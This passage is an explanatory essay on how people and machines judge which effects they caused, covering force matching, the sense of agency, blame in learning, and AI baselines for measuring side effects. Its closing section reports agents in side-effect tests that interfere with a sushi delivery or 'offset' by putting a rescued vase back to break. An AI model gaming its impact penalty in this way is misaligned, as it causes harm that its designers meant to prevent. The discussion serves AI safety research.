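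Another 15 pairs did the task face to face. In 11 of them, both partners gave back much less force than they had received, and the force died away. Takagi and colleagues don't know whether this was because of the partner's gaze, the lack of a barrier or the sight of the partner's reaction. But people who can see each other don't necessarily escalate, even if their own pushes feel weak to them. Couples in the study *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict* matched each other's blasts of noise closely without making them louder over time. Choosing the volume of a blast is quite unlike pressing on a finger, but the result suggests that the finger experiment doesn't explain every feud.

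The discount itself has held up better. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) analysed several sets of force-matching data in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, which shares two authors with the 2003 report. In one set, from 117 people, a self-made force felt 38 per cent weaker than the same force produced through a slider. (The match with the 38 per cent growth per turn in the pairs is a coincidence.) The discount was about 49 per cent in older people and 31 per cent in young adults.

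Valè and colleagues also found that the brain seems to divide the sensation by about 1.61 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. A push of 4 newtons then feels like 2.5, and a push of 0.4 feels like 0.25. If the brain subtracted a fixed half newton, people wouldn't feel the lighter push at all. Dividing by 1.61 is equivalent to subtracting only 38 per cent of an accurate prediction, so people still feel a perfectly predicted push, which the simple formula would cancel completely.

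### When a person's own movement seems to be somebody else's

People escalate because the brain discounts the sensations their own movements produce, but in schizophrenia this discounting may fail. Some patients have passivity symptoms, which *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* describes as beliefs that external forces control one's thoughts and actions. For example, a patient may lift a cup and feel that somebody else is moving his arm.

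The psychologist Christopher Frith explained this by a fault in a comparator, a mechanism that compares predicted with actual effects. Suppose the patient's arm rises by 30 degrees. If his forward model predicted 30, the residual is zero and the movement feels like his own. If it predicted only 10, he can't account for the other 20 and looks for a cause outside himself, which puts him in the same position as the fly with its head reversed. *Thalamo-cortical circuits during sensory attenuation in emerging psychosis* describes a version of the theory in which a larger mismatch makes a person more likely to judge a sensation external.

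If the theory is right, patients with schizophrenia should discount their own pushes less than other people do, and so return a force more accurately. The review *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* reports that they do. Valè and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and estimated that self-made forces felt 27 per cent weaker to patients and 41 per cent weaker to healthy people of similar age. But the groups were small, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the factors by which each group divided self-made force only just excluded zero (0.007 to 0.649). *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation* reports that people without the illness who have milder traits of the same kind also discount their own force less.

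Even a reliable difference in force matching would leave the explanation incomplete, because feeling one's own push at nearly full strength is very different from believing that a stranger made it. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* calls Frith's theory seminal but outdated. It objects that the comparator mainly corrects a movement before it has its effects, which is different from judging afterwards who produced them. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* reviews the further criticisms that people have other, often more reliable, evidence about what they did, and that they can feel in control of an action without any sensory feedback to compare.

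Many theorists therefore separate the feeling of having done something from the judgement that one did it. In *The Forward Model*, the comparator produces the feeling, and other parts of the brain combine the prediction error with context and beliefs to reach the judgement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* takes the more radical view stated in its title. If people feel in control mainly when they get what they wanted, they may feel least in control of their accidents.

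### Does prediction weaken sensation or sharpen it?

Some researchers think prediction has the opposite effect to the one the cancellation theory describes. Expecting something usually makes it easier to perceive. A traveller at the North Pole who sees a pale blur is more likely to take it for a polar bear than an elephant, and will usually be right. *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes* argues that prediction also makes the results of our own actions easier to perceive. *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes* suggests that experiments on touch may have misled people, because movement dulls touch whether or not the person predicted it.

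*Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* (Job, Kilteni and Ahmed, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 30 people, on whether a touch feels weaker or stronger when people cause it themselves. Participants received a tap on the left index finger and compared its strength with a second tap. They either triggered the first tap by pressing a sensor just above that finger with the right finger, triggered it by moving the right finger towards a distance sensor without touching anything, or kept still. The first tap felt weaker when they pressed the sensor than when they kept still, but not when they triggered it without contact.

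An earlier team had found that taps without contact felt stronger than taps delivered while participants held back a movement they were ready to make, which supported the sharpening theory. In their second experiment, Job and colleagues showed that holding back a movement itself makes a tap feel weaker, so the taps without contact had only seemed stronger by comparison.

In the third experiment, the participants, who could not see the apparatus, pressed on a real sensor in 80 per cent of trials. In the rest, the machine had withdrawn the sensor without warning, and the finger met only air. The tap still felt weaker than it did at rest, although the reduction was about a third smaller than with contact. Simultaneous touch on the moving finger therefore can't fully explain the reduction. Expecting to touch themselves was enough to weaken the sensation, as *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile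 Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* had already argued in 2006.

The case is weaker for sounds. Johnen and Zimmermann (2025), in *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, tested 330 people with tones between 40 and 80 decibels. Listeners overestimated the quiet tones and underestimated the loud ones, and both errors were larger when they produced the tone by pressing a key. But a visual cue that showed when the tone would come had about the same effect as the key press, so knowing when to expect the tone seems to have been enough to increase the errors, whoever caused it. Johnen and Zimmermann take this as evidence against the forward model. The result may not carry over to touch, since a key has no natural connection with a tone, while pressing one finger on another always produces a touch. However, a virtual-reality experiment from December 2025, *Behavioural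 and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, found a discount for sounds and none for touch.

The newest evidence favours prediction, at least when people touch themselves. For *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch* (2026), Job, Andersen and colleagues recorded magnetic signals from 24 people's brains. Participants tapped a device either directly above their left finger or 25 centimetres to the side, and both taps produced the same touch on that finger. In the half second before the touch, signalling from the cerebellum to the brain's touch area was stronger when the device was directly above the finger. Researchers have long suspected that the cerebellum is involved in forward models, and this signal came early enough to be a prediction. But the method only tests whether activity in one region helps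 to forecast activity in another, so it can't prove that the cerebellum weakened the sensation.

### Why predictability is a poor test of responsibility

If an agent used the residual to decide which harms it caused, counting those it had predicted as its own and attributing the rest to the world, it would be wrong in two of the four possible cases.

| | The agent caused the event | The agent did not cause it |
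|---|---|---|
| **Small residual** | Pressing on one's own finger | A sunrise |
| **Large residual** | An accident the agent did not foresee | An unexpected gust of wind |

Anyone with an almanac can predict the sunrise to the minute without causing it. If a gardening robot assumed that it caused whatever it could predict, and it could forecast frost perfectly, it would wrongly blame itself for every plant the frost killed.

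In the comparator's defense, a forward model is supposed to predict only the effects of the agent's own action. A command to the muscles contains no information about the sun, so a proper forward model would leave the sunrise in the residual. But the agent has to learn such a model from experience, and Wilkins and Stathis point out that its experience always mixes its own effects with everything else. They discuss a two-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground. Its forward model absorbed the pull of gravity along with the effects of its motors, so they expect it would fall over on Mars.

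Suppose a boat learns to steer while always heading downstream on a river that flows at 1 metre per second, and its motor drives it through the water at 2 metres per second. It will learn that running the motor produces a speed of 3. The residual is zero, so the boat attributes the current's effect to its motor. On a lake, the same command produces a speed of 2, which leaves a residual of −1, and the boat infers that something is holding it back. To separate the motor's effect from the current's, it has to know what would happen with the motor off. Wilkins and Stathis base their own method on this kind of comparison.

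People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise harm they are responsible for. The people who used the joystick, and those whose finger approached the distance sensor, caused the force on their finger just as surely as those who pressed on it directly, but they felt it at nearly full strength. The discount seems to depend on the action reaching the body by a familiar route, and harm done with machines often takes an unfamiliar one. Practice may help, since forward models adapt to some extent, but a beginner operating a crane can't rely on this mechanism to tell him what he has done. The robotaxi likewise failed to identify itself as the cause of the mismatch between its wheels.

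The residual fails most badly when harm is deliberate. *The Forward Model* says the comparison comes to zero when a person causes an event and has predicted it correctly. Suppose two men each shove somebody and cause an injury that we score as 10. The first only wanted to get past and expected no injury, so his residual is 10. The second expected exactly this injury, so his is 0. If each man changes his behaviour by a tenth of his residual, the first changes by 1 and the second doesn't change at all. Arkin and Ulam's military robot has the same flaw. An agent like this could keep its residuals low by forecasting its harm more accurately, without doing any less harm.

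The second man took the injury into account before he acted and decided that the shove was worth it, so an outcome that matches his forecast gives him no reason to reconsider. The small residual shows only that he understands what a shove does. To find out how much harm he caused, he has to subtract from the actual injury not his forecast but the injury that would have happened without the shove. If the victims would otherwise have been unhurt, the answer is 10 for both men.

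## How people learn less from outcomes they blame on someone else

People can rarely see what would have happened if they had acted differently, so they have to guess, and their guess affects how much they learn. Psychologists have measured this effect with games in which a hidden character sometimes changes the result.

### The bandit and the tycoon

*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments, with 80 and 255 participants. Participants imagined mining for gold in the Wild West. On each turn they chose between two mines and found either gold or worthless rocks. One mine might yield gold 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and participants had to work out which was better. In some territories, a bandit occasionally stole the gold and left rocks in its place. In others, a tycoon occasionally left extra gold.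 Participants knew which character was around but never saw him intervene, so in the bandit's territory, rocks could mean either a poor mine or a theft.

Suppose the bandit strikes on 30 per cent of turns. If somebody digs 100 times in the better mine, the bandit leaves rocks 30 times. On the other 70 turns, the mine itself yields rocks 21 times. So 51 turns end in rocks, and the probability that the mine produced the rocks on any one of them is 21/51, or about 0.41. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

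| Probability that the outcome reflects the chosen mine | Bandit's territory | Tycoon's territory |
|---|---|---|
| Gold from the 70 per cent mine | 1 | 0.62 |
| Gold from the 30 per cent mine | 1 | 0.41 |
| Rocks from the 70 per cent mine | 0.41 | 1 |
| Rocks from the 30 per cent mine | 0.62 | 1 |

Gold in the bandit's territory must have come from the mine, because the bandit never leaves any. A sensible participant should therefore learn more from gold than from rocks there, and more from rocks than from gold in the tycoon's territory. Dorfman and colleagues found both patterns. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, learning rates were lower, but still above zero, when participants believed that the hidden character had intervened. This was true whether or not they knew how often he intervened.

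### Learning in proportion to the blame

The rule that Dorfman and colleagues proposed for this behaviour adds one term to ordinary learning from prediction errors:

change in value = learning rate × probability that the outcome reflects one's own choice × prediction error

Suppose the warehouse robot values reversing out of an aisle at 5. It reverses out and a shelf collapses, an outcome worth −5, so the prediction error is −10. The learning rate is 0.1. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that it caused the collapse, the value changes by 0.1 × 0.9 × (−10) = −0.9, to 4.1. If it is 20 per cent sure, the value changes by 0.1 × 0.2 × (−10) = −0.2, to 4.8. A robot that ignored what caused the collapse would lower the value to 4 in both cases.

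A robot with this rule never has to decide whether it caused a particular collapse. Suppose there are ten collapses, and the robot gives each a 0.9 probability of being its fault. If those probabilities are accurate, it caused about nine of them. It should have lowered the value by 1 for each of those nine and by nothing for the other, which averages 0.9 per collapse. The rule produces this average without identifying the collapse the robot didn't cause. But it doesn't account for which mistake would be worse, so designers who worry more about a robot overlooking harm it caused than about it blaming itself for harm it didn't cause would have to add that separately.

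The rule also leads to accurate estimates of the mines' value in the long run. In the bandit's territory, the bandit leaves 70 per cent of turns alone, and the better mine yields gold on 70 per cent of those, or 49 per cent of all turns. If gold counts as 1 and rocks as 0, somebody who doesn't account for the bandit will end up valuing the mine at about 0.49. Somebody who follows the rule and knows how often the bandit strikes will end up at about 0.7, the mine's true value.

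In *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues had 31 people play the game in a brain scanner. After each result, participants said whether they thought the hidden character had intervened. The researchers compared three models of the participants' choices. Two used the rule above, either with the true intervention rate of 30 per cent or with the rate at which each participant suspected an intervention. The third left out causal inference and gave each participant four learning rates, one for gold and one for rocks in each territory. The model using participants' own suspicions had an 82 per cent probability of being the one that describes the most people in the wider population, compared with 17 per cent for the model using the true rate and 0.1 per cent for the one without causal inference.

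The effect on any single choice was small. In the earlier sample of 255, people were more likely to return to a mine after rocks they blamed on the hidden character than after rocks they blamed on their own choice, but the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The 31 people in the scanner showed the same overall pattern, though none of the individual comparisons was significant.

### Two prediction errors in the brain

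The striatum, a region deep in the brain, responds to reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards. Dorfman and colleagues found that activity in its lower front part matched the ordinary prediction error better than an error weighted by the probability that the participant's choice was responsible for the outcome. Activity higher up and further back matched the weighted error better. Activity in the right anterior insula and right inferior frontal gyrus tracked the probability. A further analysis suggested that the insula passes information about this probability to the upper striatum.

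It would make sense for the brain to keep both versions. Some theories of the striatum hold that one part learns how good a situation is while another learns how good an action is. Rocks count against a territory even if the bandit left them, and a miner should remember that when deciding where to go next, but they count against the choice of mine only if the mine produced them. The same distinction separates what the warehouse robot learns about old shelving from what it learns about reversing.

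The evidence for this anatomical split is weaker than it sounds. The two versions of the prediction error were strongly correlated (0.81), and when the researchers included both in the same analysis, they found no significant difference anywhere in the brain. The split appeared only when they tested which version better fitted the activity at each spot. They also couldn't separate prediction errors from the simpler difference between winning and losing. Dorfman's doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms Underlying the Influence of Agency on Learning* (2019), had reported a different pattern, in which beliefs about agency affected both parts of the striatum but in opposite directions.

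The brain's response to mistakes also seems to separate surprise from blame. The University of Iowa announced that the brain can distinguish a person's own error from a blameless bad outcome in one second (*Iowa researchers find brain separates outcomes when human error is the cause*, 2023). Choo, Mather and Wessel (2023) published the research in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscience News gives the sample as 76 young adults.

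People usually slow down after a mistake, perhaps to avoid another one or perhaps just because they are surprised. Choo and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp to separate these explanations. They concluded that the brain first responds to a mistake as it does to any surprising event, and that only its later response is specific to errors. The one second in the announcement therefore covers two stages, and in the first the brain has not yet distinguished its own mistake from somebody else's. In the university's account, which Medical Xpress (2023) reprinted as *Exploring how the human brain takes stock of blame*, Wessel says the error-specific systems trigger adaptive responses such as strategic slowing. Slowing down briefly is a much smaller change than learning to act differently in the future.

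### Why a bigger miss doesn't bring a much bigger correction

People discount what they didn't cause even without a story about a bandit. In *Relevance of error* (2009), Kunlin Wei and Konrad Körding applied similar reasoning to movement. Someone who reaches for a target and misses slightly has probably misjudged the movement and should correct it next time. If they miss by a long way, something more likely jogged their arm, and correcting for that would make their next attempt worse. So the correction should grow with the size of the error, but less than proportionally.

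Suppose a person corrects a fifth of any error that is his own. If he misses by 2 degrees and there is a 0.9 probability that the error is his own, he should correct 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36 degrees. If he misses by 10 degrees and the probability is 0.4, he should correct 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8 degrees. The second error is five times as large, but the correction is only a little more than twice as large.

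In *Error Size Shape Relationships between Motor Variability and Implicit Motor Adaptation*, people whose movements varied a lot corrected more for a 12-degree error than people with steadier movements. The paper speculates that what counts as a large error depends on who makes it. People with more variable movements have missed by that much before, so they may be readier to believe that the miss was their own. However, earlier experiments with sudden disturbances found no significant relationship between how variable people's movements were and how fast they adapted.

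Past errors also affect how people divide blame between parts of their own body. If someone swings a bat with both hands and misses the ball, either arm or a gust of wind could be at fault. *Motor Control* describes an experiment in which people steered one cursor with both arms, without seeing either arm. The less skilful hand corrected more and adapted more, and follow-up experiments showed that this depended on which hand had been making more errors recently. Each hand's recent errors set the starting probability that it was at fault, just as the record of earlier collapses did for the warehouse robot.

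In the model from *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances*, people can also learn from disturbances that are not their own. The model has one estimate of how far the body is out of alignment and another of how far the world is distorting the movement. The estimate for the world changes only to the extent that the disturbance seems relevant, and it hardly fades. A person can therefore remember what he has learned about a strange tool and use it the next time he picks the tool up, without applying the same correction to everything else he does.

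Many experiments have found that corrections don't grow in proportion to errors, but this doesn't prove that people are working out who is to blame. If the nervous system could correct only so much at a time, the curve of correction against error size would also flatten. The curve in *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* comes mainly from a 2021 experiment by Tsay and colleagues. Participants reached for a target, and a cursor appeared at an angle of 0 to 90 degrees to it. The experimenters chose the angle, and the direction in which the participant's hand moved had no effect on it. Participants had caused none of these errors, so someone who judged cause perfectly would have corrected nothing. Their movements shifted anyway, which is a mild form of false guilt that happens without deliberate judgement.

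### How the inference goes wrong

A learner who weights outcomes by their probable cause needs a good estimate of how often other causes intervene. People's estimates seem to be skewed in their own favour. In the scanner experiment, the hidden character intervened equally often in both territories, but across the two, participants blamed him for rocks more often than they credited him with gold.

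Suppose a miner believes that the bandit strikes on half of all turns, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Under the rule, the value that he eventually gives a mine is

share of turns that yield gold / share of turns on which he thinks the bandit stays away.

For the better mine this is 0.49 / 0.5, or 0.98, although the mine is worth only 0.7. For the worse mine it is 0.21 / 0.5, or 0.42, instead of 0.3. He still prefers the better mine, so his mistake doesn't change which one he chooses. His forecasts of how often he will find gold are also right. He thinks the bandit leaves half of the turns alone and expects the better mine to yield gold on 98 per cent of those, so he expects gold on 49 per cent of all turns, which is what he gets. He could dig for years without discovering that he blames the bandit too much. He would find out only if somebody caught the bandit or if he could inspect the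 mine for signs of theft.

A high opinion of one's own choice can persist in a similar way. If a miner knows the bandit's true rate and thinks that his mine yields gold 90 per cent of the time, he will put the probability that a load of rocks reflects the mine at only 0.07 / 0.37, or about 0.19. He will correct an exaggerated opinion slowly, because he discounts most of the evidence against it. If he is certain that the mine never yields rocks, the probability is zero and he will never learn otherwise. An agent that was certain its harmful actions were harmless would likewise never learn that they cause harm.

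Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied misplaced blame with a version of whack-a-mole. Participants had 800 milliseconds to touch a cartoon mole on a screen, then received positive or negative feedback. In some periods the feedback was positive only if they had hit close enough to the mole's centre, and in others it was random. The periods changed without warning, after about 28 turns on average. After each turn, participants said whether they thought skill or chance determined the feedback, and how confident they were. The researchers analysed the answers of 51 of the 66 participants, excluding those who did no better than guessing or who nearly always gave the same answer.

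After positive feedback, participants were more likely to say that skill had determined the outcome. When skill did determine the outcome, they identified the cause correctly more often for successes than for failures, because they blamed chance for some of their own misses. When chance determined it, they were correct more often for failures, because they took credit for some of their lucky successes.

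Players could make both errors because of a single mistake about their own ability. Suppose a hit must land within 10 millimetres of the centre to succeed, but a player thinks 20 millimetres is close enough. He hits the mole 15 millimetres from the centre. If skill determines the feedback, it is negative. He thinks his hit was close enough, so he concludes that the feedback is random. If chance determines the feedback, it may be positive. This should make him suspect chance, but he expected positive feedback, so he concludes that skill determines it.

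Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model of this reasoning to each participant's answers. On average, participants seemed to place the boundary almost twice as far from the centre as it really was. The model also allowed for bias in how participants treated good and bad feedback after receiving it. They tended to say "skill" after positive feedback, but an unexpected success moved them further towards "chance" than an unexpected failure did.

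The distorted boundary mattered most to the model's fit. Forcing the model to use the true boundary worsened the fit by about 62 points on a standard measure, while removing either difference between good and bad feedback worsened it by 38 points or less. If people sincerely think they hit the centre, telling them to be more honest about their failures would not help much, and it would be better to show them where their finger landed. But Okamoto and colleagues acknowledge that participants may instead have known where they hit and been wrong about how strict the game was. In that case, they would need to see the boundary as well.

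Participants were more confident in their answers about what caused negative feedback when it was random than when it depended on their skill. For positive feedback, their confidence did not differ. Some of the extra confidence was reasonable, because participants were also more often right about negative feedback when it was random. But when negative feedback followed a real miss, their confidence was a worse guide to whether they had identified the cause correctly. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the bias made people overconfident in blaming outside causes, but not in taking credit for success.

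Participants' movements seem to have been less easily misled than their judgement. They hit closer to the centre on the turn after negative feedback than on the turn after positive feedback, even when they had just said that chance was in control. Some of this improvement may have occurred because a bad attempt tends to be followed by a more typical one. It could also mean that people correct their movements after failures they have already blamed on chance, just as Tsay's participants corrected for errors they hadn't caused.

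People can blame outside causes for bad results too often and still be hard on themselves. In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, participants learned about their own abilities from feedback that they might suspect somebody had manipulated. They changed their beliefs less when they thought the feedback was manipulated, and they were more suspicious when it was worse than expected. Yet overall, disappointing feedback changed their beliefs more than encouraging feedback did, especially among people with more symptoms of depression or lower self-esteem. So counting how often people blame outside causes doesn't show how much they learn from failure.

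Children may show the same gap between judging and learning. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* describes a hidden-agent game, similar to Dorfman's, in which children blamed or credited the hidden agent more often than adolescents and adults did. But children may have relied less on those judgements when learning which choices were good, perhaps because they were less sure of them. A machine could have the same weakness if it correctly explained an accident but ignored the explanation when it updated its values.

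### When somebody else gets hurt

Most of this evidence comes from people who were not hurting anybody. Players in Dorfman's mining game thought they were playing for small amounts of money, though those in the scanner all received the same $5 bonus. In the reaching experiments, people missed targets. Okamoto's players could lose a bonus, and the experiments in Iowa and on beliefs about ability involved mistakes and disappointing feedback. People might weigh causes quite differently if their choices injured somebody.

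In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020), participants learned to avoid electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. Model-free learning strengthens or weakens an action according to what followed it. Model-based learning takes more effort because it uses a world model to work out how the action led to the result. Participants relied more on model-free learning when the shocks were for the stranger.

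Model-free learning is bad at recognising flukes. Suppose a driver sets out on his usual route, a closed road sends him down an unfamiliar street, and he injures a cyclist there. With model-free learning, he becomes warier of his usual route because he chose it before the injury. With model-based learning, he takes into account that the road is rarely closed, so he becomes warier of the unfamiliar street and keeps his usual route. If people lean towards model-free learning when others are at risk, they may be especially prone to give up harmless habits after an accident. Lockwood and colleagues found that the balance between the two kinds of learning varied with people's moral judgements, so some people may be more prone to this than others.

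Their finding doesn't show that people blame themselves more for a stranger's injury, since people can learn in a model-free way without judging who is to blame. To test that, researchers could combine the two designs, so that sometimes the participant's choices shock a stranger and sometimes a hidden character sends the shocks. The results are hard to predict, because Okamoto's players were too quick to blame chance for their own failures, while the card players who believed they were sending noise into somebody's headphones blamed themselves for blasts that had nothing to do with their choices.

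## Measuring an agent's effects against doing nothing

An agent always observes its own effects mixed with those of the world around it, which is why the boat on the river attributed the current's push to its motor. To separate the two, Wilkins and Stathis propose comparing the effects of acting with those of doing nothing, and their method lets a program learn this comparison from experience.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

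The method needs one action that counts as doing nothing, which Wilkins and Stathis call the null action. In a video game, this is pressing no button. The agent's effect is then

own effect = expected next observation after the action − expected next observation after the null action

where both expectations start from the same current observation. If the agent takes the null action, its effect is zero by definition, and every change belongs to the world.

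When comparing an action with doing nothing, it matters that both start from the same observation. Suppose a robot tries to step forward, and the space ahead is free half the time. On average the action moves it half a step, a distance it never moves on any single try. If the robot accounts for what it can see, the effect is a full step when the space is free and zero when something is in the way.

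A single neural network learns to estimate both the agent's effect and the world's. The agent acts and records how its observation changed. The network then predicts the change twice from the same starting point, once for the action the agent took and once for the null action. The second prediction estimates the world's effect, and the first minus the second estimates the agent's. The two estimates add up to the first prediction, so training can compare their sum with the recorded change, and nobody has to label which part the agent caused. The network learns about the null action from times when the agent did nothing and extrapolates to other situations, so the agent has to do nothing some of the time.

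The framework also rests on three assumptions that a real machine can easily break. First, the world's contribution must be the same whatever the agent does. This fails on a sailing boat because the wind pushes harder on a raised sail, and the subtraction credits all of the extra push to the crew. Second, the effect of an action must not change over time, as it would if a motor wore out. Third, the agent must choose its actions based only on what it observes. If a remote operator brakes a robotaxi whenever he sees ice on his monitor, and the car's records include the braking but not the ice, a network trained on those records would learn that braking causes skids.

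Wilkins and Stathis tested the method in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left, right or not at all. The network separated the effects of the pushes from those of gravity, which the two-legged robot's forward model had not done. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the network attributed the chicken's movement to the agent and the cars' movement to the world. In the third environment, the agent turned its view while standing on a rotating platform. If the agent turns 5 degrees left as the platform turns 5 degrees right, the view doesn't change. But if the network predicts that the view would have shifted 5 degrees had the agent done nothing, it can attribute the cancellation to the agent's turn. The network separated the two rotations in such cases, with some help from the platform's colour,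 which indicated which way it would turn next. The main paper presents these results as graphs and images, without accuracy scores, so it is hard to tell how often the method fails.

The method looks only one step ahead, which is a more serious limitation for judging harm. In Cartpole, Wilkins and Stathis count the speed left over from earlier pushes as part of the world's effect. This makes sense for balancing a pole, but if the agent pushed the cart towards somebody's hand a second ago and is doing nothing when the cart hits it, the method attributes the collision to the world. Wilkins and Stathis suggest comparing several steps at a time with several steps of doing nothing, but leave this to future work.

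Subtracting one average from another can also hide harm completely. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the patients who get no treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Compared with doing nothing, both raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without it, which is 10 in every 100 patients treated.

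Richens and colleagues avoid this by making the comparison for each patient and counting only the losses:

harm = max(0, how well off the person would have been under the default action − how well off the person is)

The default action here is no treatment. Since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, the formula averages over what might have happened to that patient. Estimating that average requires both a causal model of how the treatment works and data on how many patients recovered.

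### Comparing with the average action

Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, reject doing nothing as the comparison. In their example, an agent near a bomb escapes if it moves right, but the blast damages its health if it moves left or stays where it is. Standing still has no effect compared with doing nothing, so the agent bears no blame for an injury it could easily have avoided. Asking whether any other action would have changed the outcome attributes too much to the agent. An agent standing idly beside a box would count as controlling the box, because it could have pushed it.

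People seem to judge causes by comparing what happened with what normally happens. Corcoll and colleagues turn this into a formula by treating the average over all available actions as normal:

own effect = change after the action taken − average change over all actions

Suppose the blast costs 10 points of health. Averaged over moving left, staying and moving right, the loss is 6.67. Standing still is therefore to blame for the extra 3.33, and moving right gets credit for saving 6.67. The explosion itself happens whatever the agent does, so it drops out. (Corcoll and colleagues describe unchanged health as the normal outcome, which would put the whole loss of 10 down to standing still, but an average over these three actions doesn't give that result.)

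Their program, the Controlled Effect Network, learns the average instead of trying every action. One branch of the network receives the current image and predicts how it will change. This branch doesn't receive the agent's chosen action, so its best prediction is the average. The other branch does receive the action, and predicts the rest of the change. Training compares the sum of the two predictions with the actual change, and also pushes the first branch to predict as much of the change as it can by itself.

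The researchers trained the network on 500,000 examples of random play. They compared it with the Attentive Dynamics Model, which predicts the action taken between two consecutive images and marks the parts of the image it relied on as the parts the agent controls. They scored each model by hiding all the pixels except those it had marked as controlled, then testing how well a classifier could tell from the remaining pixels how an object had changed. Scores run from 0 to 1 and should be high for things the agent controls and low for everything else.

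| Game and object | Under the agent's control? | Controlled Effect Network | Attentive Dynamics Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders: the agent's own figure | Yes | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Spiders: a wandering spider | No | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Clusters: boxes that the agent pushes | Yes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights: a light with a distant button | Yes | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: the agent's own figure | Yes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
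| Montezuma's Revenge: a moving skull | No | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The Attentive Dynamics Model guessed the action correctly about 88 per cent of the time but did badly at detecting most of what the action had changed. Corcoll and colleagues had expected it to have trouble with the boxes, because it can infer the action from the agent's movement alone. An agent that relied on such a model could correctly identify the action it had taken and still miss that it had knocked someone down. The Controlled Effect Network did much better on the boxes, though its score there varied widely (±0.37).

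With the average as the baseline, though, an agent oddly gets less blame for each harmful action when it has more of them to choose from. If the agent near the bomb has eight more actions that leave it within range of the blast, it loses 10 points under ten of its eleven actions. The average loss rises to 9.09, and the blame for standing still falls to 0.91.

Habitually harmful actions have a similar effect, because the network can only average over the actions in its data. If a robot takes a route that does 10 points of damage on 95 per cent of its trips, and a harmless route on the rest, the network will treat a loss of 9.5 as normal. It will then attribute only 0.5 points to the robot on each damaging trip. Corcoll and colleagues recommend training on random actions for this reason. They also think a fixed formula for what is normal is far from ideal, and that an agent should learn what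 is normal from the context.

A simulator can remove the dependence on habit. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, also subtract an average over actions, but they calculate it by running the simulator from the same moment once for each action, with the same random events every time. Anything the action doesn't affect is identical in all the runs, so it cancels exactly. They tested this on simulated robots, with 64 irrelevant, constantly changing numbers mixed into the robots' observations. For a robot arm, their model picked the best of five actions 96 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for an ordinary world model of the same size. For a walking robot, it did little better than the ordinary model (31 per cent against 30, where guessing would give 20). Another limitation is that a real accident can't be rerun with the same random events.

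### One vase, three baselines

A baseline can also change what an agent does. Designers often want an agent to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without having to list every possible kind of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

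score = reward − penalty rate × distance between the actual state and the baseline state

Researchers have compared three baselines for measuring an agent's effects: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at just the current step.

A simplified version of one of their tests, which involved a vase on a conveyor belt, shows how the baselines differ. Suppose the test lasts 20 steps and the vase, if left alone, will fall off the belt and break after step 5. A robot earns 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt, which it does at step 1. It can then leave the vase in safety or put it back on the belt at step 2, in which case the vase breaks after step 7. The robot loses 1 point for every step at which the vase is whole in reality but broken in the baseline, or the other way round. The last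 two columns are for a second robot, which has another job and earns nothing for saving the vase.

| Baseline | Earns 50, leaves the vase safe | Earns 50, puts it back | Other job, ignores the vase | Other job, saves the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 50 | 37 | −15 | 0 |
| Never having acted | 35 | 48 | 0 | −15 |
| Doing nothing at this step, compared immediately | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
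| Doing nothing at this step, compared by forecast | 35 | 22 | 0 | −15 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the first robot behaves well, but the second has an incentive to interfere. It loses 15 points for a breakage it didn't cause, a form of false guilt, and can avoid the loss by taking the vase off the belt. This might please the vase's owner, but Krakovna and colleagues also put a dish of sushi on the belt, on its way to a hungry customer. With this baseline and two of their three measures of distance, the agent took the sushi away, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten the sushi.

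Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that motive, since the vase would have broken anyway. But now the first robot loses 15 points for leaving the vase safe, and only 2 for putting it back. It scores best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back, which researchers call offsetting. Most of the agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline did so. The exceptions included agents penalized only for irreversible losses, which had nothing to offset because lifting a vase can be reversed. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, points out that an agent with a motive to offset ignores any harm that the reversal itself may do. This baseline also misses harm that the robot causes. The vase was safe until the robot put it back, but the robot isn't penalized when it breaks, because it would have broken if the robot had never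 existed.

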